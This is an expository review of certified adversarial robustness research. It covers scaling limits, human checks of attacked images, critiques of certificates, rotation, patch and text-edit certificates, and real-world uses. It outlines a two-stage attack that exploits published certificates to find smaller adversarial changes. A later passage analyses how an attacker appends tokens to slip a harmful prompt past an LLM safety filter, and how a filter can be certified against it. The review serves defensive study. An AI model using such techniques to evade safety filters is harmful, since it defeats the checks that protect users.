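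Even with unlimited training images of perfect quality, the fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. The exact figure means little, because the projection extends far beyond the data and covers only one family of networks. The projection also assumes that training methods stay the same, but it is good evidence that scaling up the current method won't be enough.

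### Images that people also get wrong

The predicted plateau could come from an error in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to classify correctly. To find out which, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had got wrong. If people could classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the plateau.

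The team counted an image as valid if one of the four raters labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if any two did so with any confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced an image that the network and most raters assigned to the same wrong class. These images aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the correct answer has arguably changed. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

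The finding suggests that classes overlap more at 8/255 than the distances between existing photographs imply. But people could still recognise the other 1,902 images, so overlap explains only about 28% of the network's errors. The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people, and three researchers are a small sample.

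### Can an attacked input have a certificate?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their first argument is that an adversarial example can itself have a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves an input of class A from (1, 0.6) to (0, 0) in the toy classifier. The score falls from 0.4 to −5, so the classifier now wrongly answers B, and a valid certificate guarantees that answer within a radius of 1.

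However, the certificate does give a lower bound on how far the attacker moved the input. If the attacker had moved it by 1 or less, the original would be inside the certified ball and would have received the same answer. The attacker moved it by 1.17. In general, an attack that changes the answer and ends at a point with certified radius r must have moved the input by more than r. A defender who knows that no attacker can move an input by more than r can therefore trust that no attack has changed the answer.

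Cullen, Montague and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees the model's answer won't change when the attacker has a known limit. Their objection is strongest when the attacker has no such limit, as is usual in security, where a spammer can rewrite a whole message. They add that many certified radii are too small to rule out even attacks that use invisible changes.

### Can a certificate help an attacker?

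The second argument is that certificates tell an attacker where to look. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses them in two stages:

1. No successful attack lies within the certified radius, so the attacker jumps slightly beyond it, in the direction that narrows the gap between the top two classes. The attacker repeats this until the answer changes.
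2. The new, wrong answer also has a certified radius. The attacker can move back towards the original by almost that distance without losing the wrong answer, which makes the change smaller.

In the toy classifier, the certified radius at the input (3, 1) is 1.6. Moving the input by 1.76, 10% more than this radius, takes the score to −0.8, where the certified radius is 0.16. Moving it back by 90% of the new radius leaves a total change of 1.616, only 1% more than the smallest change that flips the classification.

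Cullen, Liu and colleagues tested the attack mainly on smoothed image classifiers. It produced the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They recommend keeping certificates and class probabilities confidential.

Every successful change is larger than the original input's certified radius, so the attack doesn't break any certificate. It finds existing weaknesses using smaller changes that are harder to detect. Keeping certificates secret would do little against the attackers in these tests. They could compute gradients through the model, and anyone with that much access can usually calculate the certificates too. Secrecy might help more when outsiders can see only a model's answers, but the main tests didn't measure how much a published certificate would help such an attacker.

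### Can users tell what a certificate is worth?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues also argue that users can't easily judge or compare certificates. A radius of 2 means little unless the user knows how far apart ordinary inputs are, and papers rarely compare the memory and time that different methods need. The annual verification contest makes this comparison for verifiers, but not for smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

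Results from Melis and colleagues support this complaint. The rival method CC-DIST had a published certified accuracy of 64.60% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When they ran it with the same software, teacher network and settings as their own method, it reached 59.80%. They acknowledge that more tuning might close some of this gap, but nearly five points is more than most papers in this field report as an advance.

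Another complaint is that research code isn't ready for secure use. Cullen, Montague and colleagues want a shared, audited library, like those for data privacy. The errors that Tobler and colleagues found in the GloRo certifier justify this concern.

Finally, they worry that the word "guarantee" will make users careless about other protections. One reply they discuss is that even a partial guarantee improves security, but they answer that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. Another is that today's methods are meant for experts who understand the limits, but they answer that people without technical training will eventually rely on these systems. Their worry is plausible, but they cite no study of how users respond to robustness certificates. Defences without certificates can also create false confidence, as the falling scores on RobustBench show.

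### Rotations and patches

Some harmless changes to an image are enormous when measured pixel by pixel. If a CIFAR-10-sized image consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L-infinity change is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 change is about 55. No useful L2 or L-infinity certificate could cover that, so shifts, rotations and changes of size need separate certificates.

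A rotation depends only on its angle, so a verifier can cover a range of angles with many small certificates. If turning an image by one degree moves it by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, an L2 certificate with radius 0.14 covers turns of up to 0.28 degrees either way. Covering every angle from −10 to 10 degrees then takes 36 such certificates. The same method works for resizing, but covering rotation and resizing together takes a grid of about 36 × 36 certificates. The method also requires a proven limit on how fast the image changes between the checked angles, including the effects of recalculating pixel values.

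Patches need a different method, because an attacker can draw anything inside them. One method classifies each narrow band of the image separately, then counts the votes. For example, a 32-pixel-wide image has 32 bands that are four pixels wide, if bands may wrap around the edge. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight of them. If class A has 25 votes and class B has 7, the worst patch switches eight votes from A to B, and A still wins 17 to 15. This certificate holds for any patch of that width, whatever its contents. However, each vote uses only an eighth of the image, which makes ordinary mistakes more likely.

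### Edits to text

For text, a common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. Checking every possible edit quickly becomes impractical. A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has about 28,000 versions one edit away, and hundreds of millions two edits away. Interval bounds don't work directly, because they need inputs of fixed length. Even for texts of one length, a box that allows any character at any position contains every possible text, not just those a few edits away.

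In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) extend the Lipschitz constant to text. Inside a network, a text becomes a sequence of vectors. They measure the distance between two sequences by the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the length of their difference.

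They then bound how much each layer can magnify this distance. A convolution combines several neighbouring positions, so its bound is the sum of the norms of its weight matrices for those positions. Multiplying the bounds for all layers gives a limit G on how much one edit can change the margin. The number of certified edits is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With G = 1, a margin of 2.7 certifies two edits and a margin of 0.9 certifies none. Training keeps each layer's bound at 1, and computing the certificate takes one run of the network.

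The method was about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, it certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. The figure for two edits is very low. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would have 25% certified accuracy against any number of edits.

The method also covers only convolutional classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe earlier work that verified transformers against synonym substitutions, and smoothing methods whose certificates against insertions and deletions hold with high probability.

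### What remains unproved for language models

A certificate against one or two character edits is far from what a chatbot would need, since its users can write anything. Even a single edit can change the right answer, for example by turning "now" into "not". A chatbot also writes long replies instead of choosing from a few classes, so proving that its first word is stable would leave the rest of the reply uncertified. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

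A filter that checks prompts before they reach the model is easier to certify. Suppose an attacker tries to hide a harmful request from the filter by adding up to 20 tokens to the end. The filter can check the full prompt and the 20 versions made by removing 1 to 20 tokens from the end, and block the prompt if any of them looks harmful. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the added tokens cannot get it past the filter.

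This guarantee requires a lot of computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to three insertions, the filter would have to check about 167,000 versions. More checks also cause more false alarms. If each check flagged 1% of harmless texts and the errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover rephrased requests, and it doesn't prove that the model's reply is harmless.

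A decade of work has not produced a strong defence even for a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues see this as a warning that making larger, general-purpose models robust may be impractical.

### Certificates in aviation, medicine and driving

Certification research remained at "low levels of technology readiness" in 2025, according to Cullen, Montague and colleagues. Aviation has the most suitable problems because a network such as ACAS Xu has only five inputs. A verifier can prove a property for a range of flight situations before the aircraft takes off. But ACAS Xu is a prototype, and the proofs cover specific properties, not the safety of the whole system.

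Brau and colleagues report that researchers have begun to test Lipschitz networks that outline structures in medical scans. Such a network classifies every pixel, so one scan needs many certificates.

Driving requires answers in a fraction of a second. Brau and colleagues consider both complete verification and the faster relaxations too slow for real-time use. Smoothing is also too slow, because certifying one photograph usually takes thousands of runs of the network. Lipschitz networks are fast enough in principle, but their certified accuracy on varied photographs is still low.

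Where there is more time, an organisation could have a person check inputs that lack a certificate. This fits the suggestion by Cullen, Montague and colleagues that certificates should be one part of wider risk management. With LipNeXt on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14, a person might have to check up to 59% of the images.
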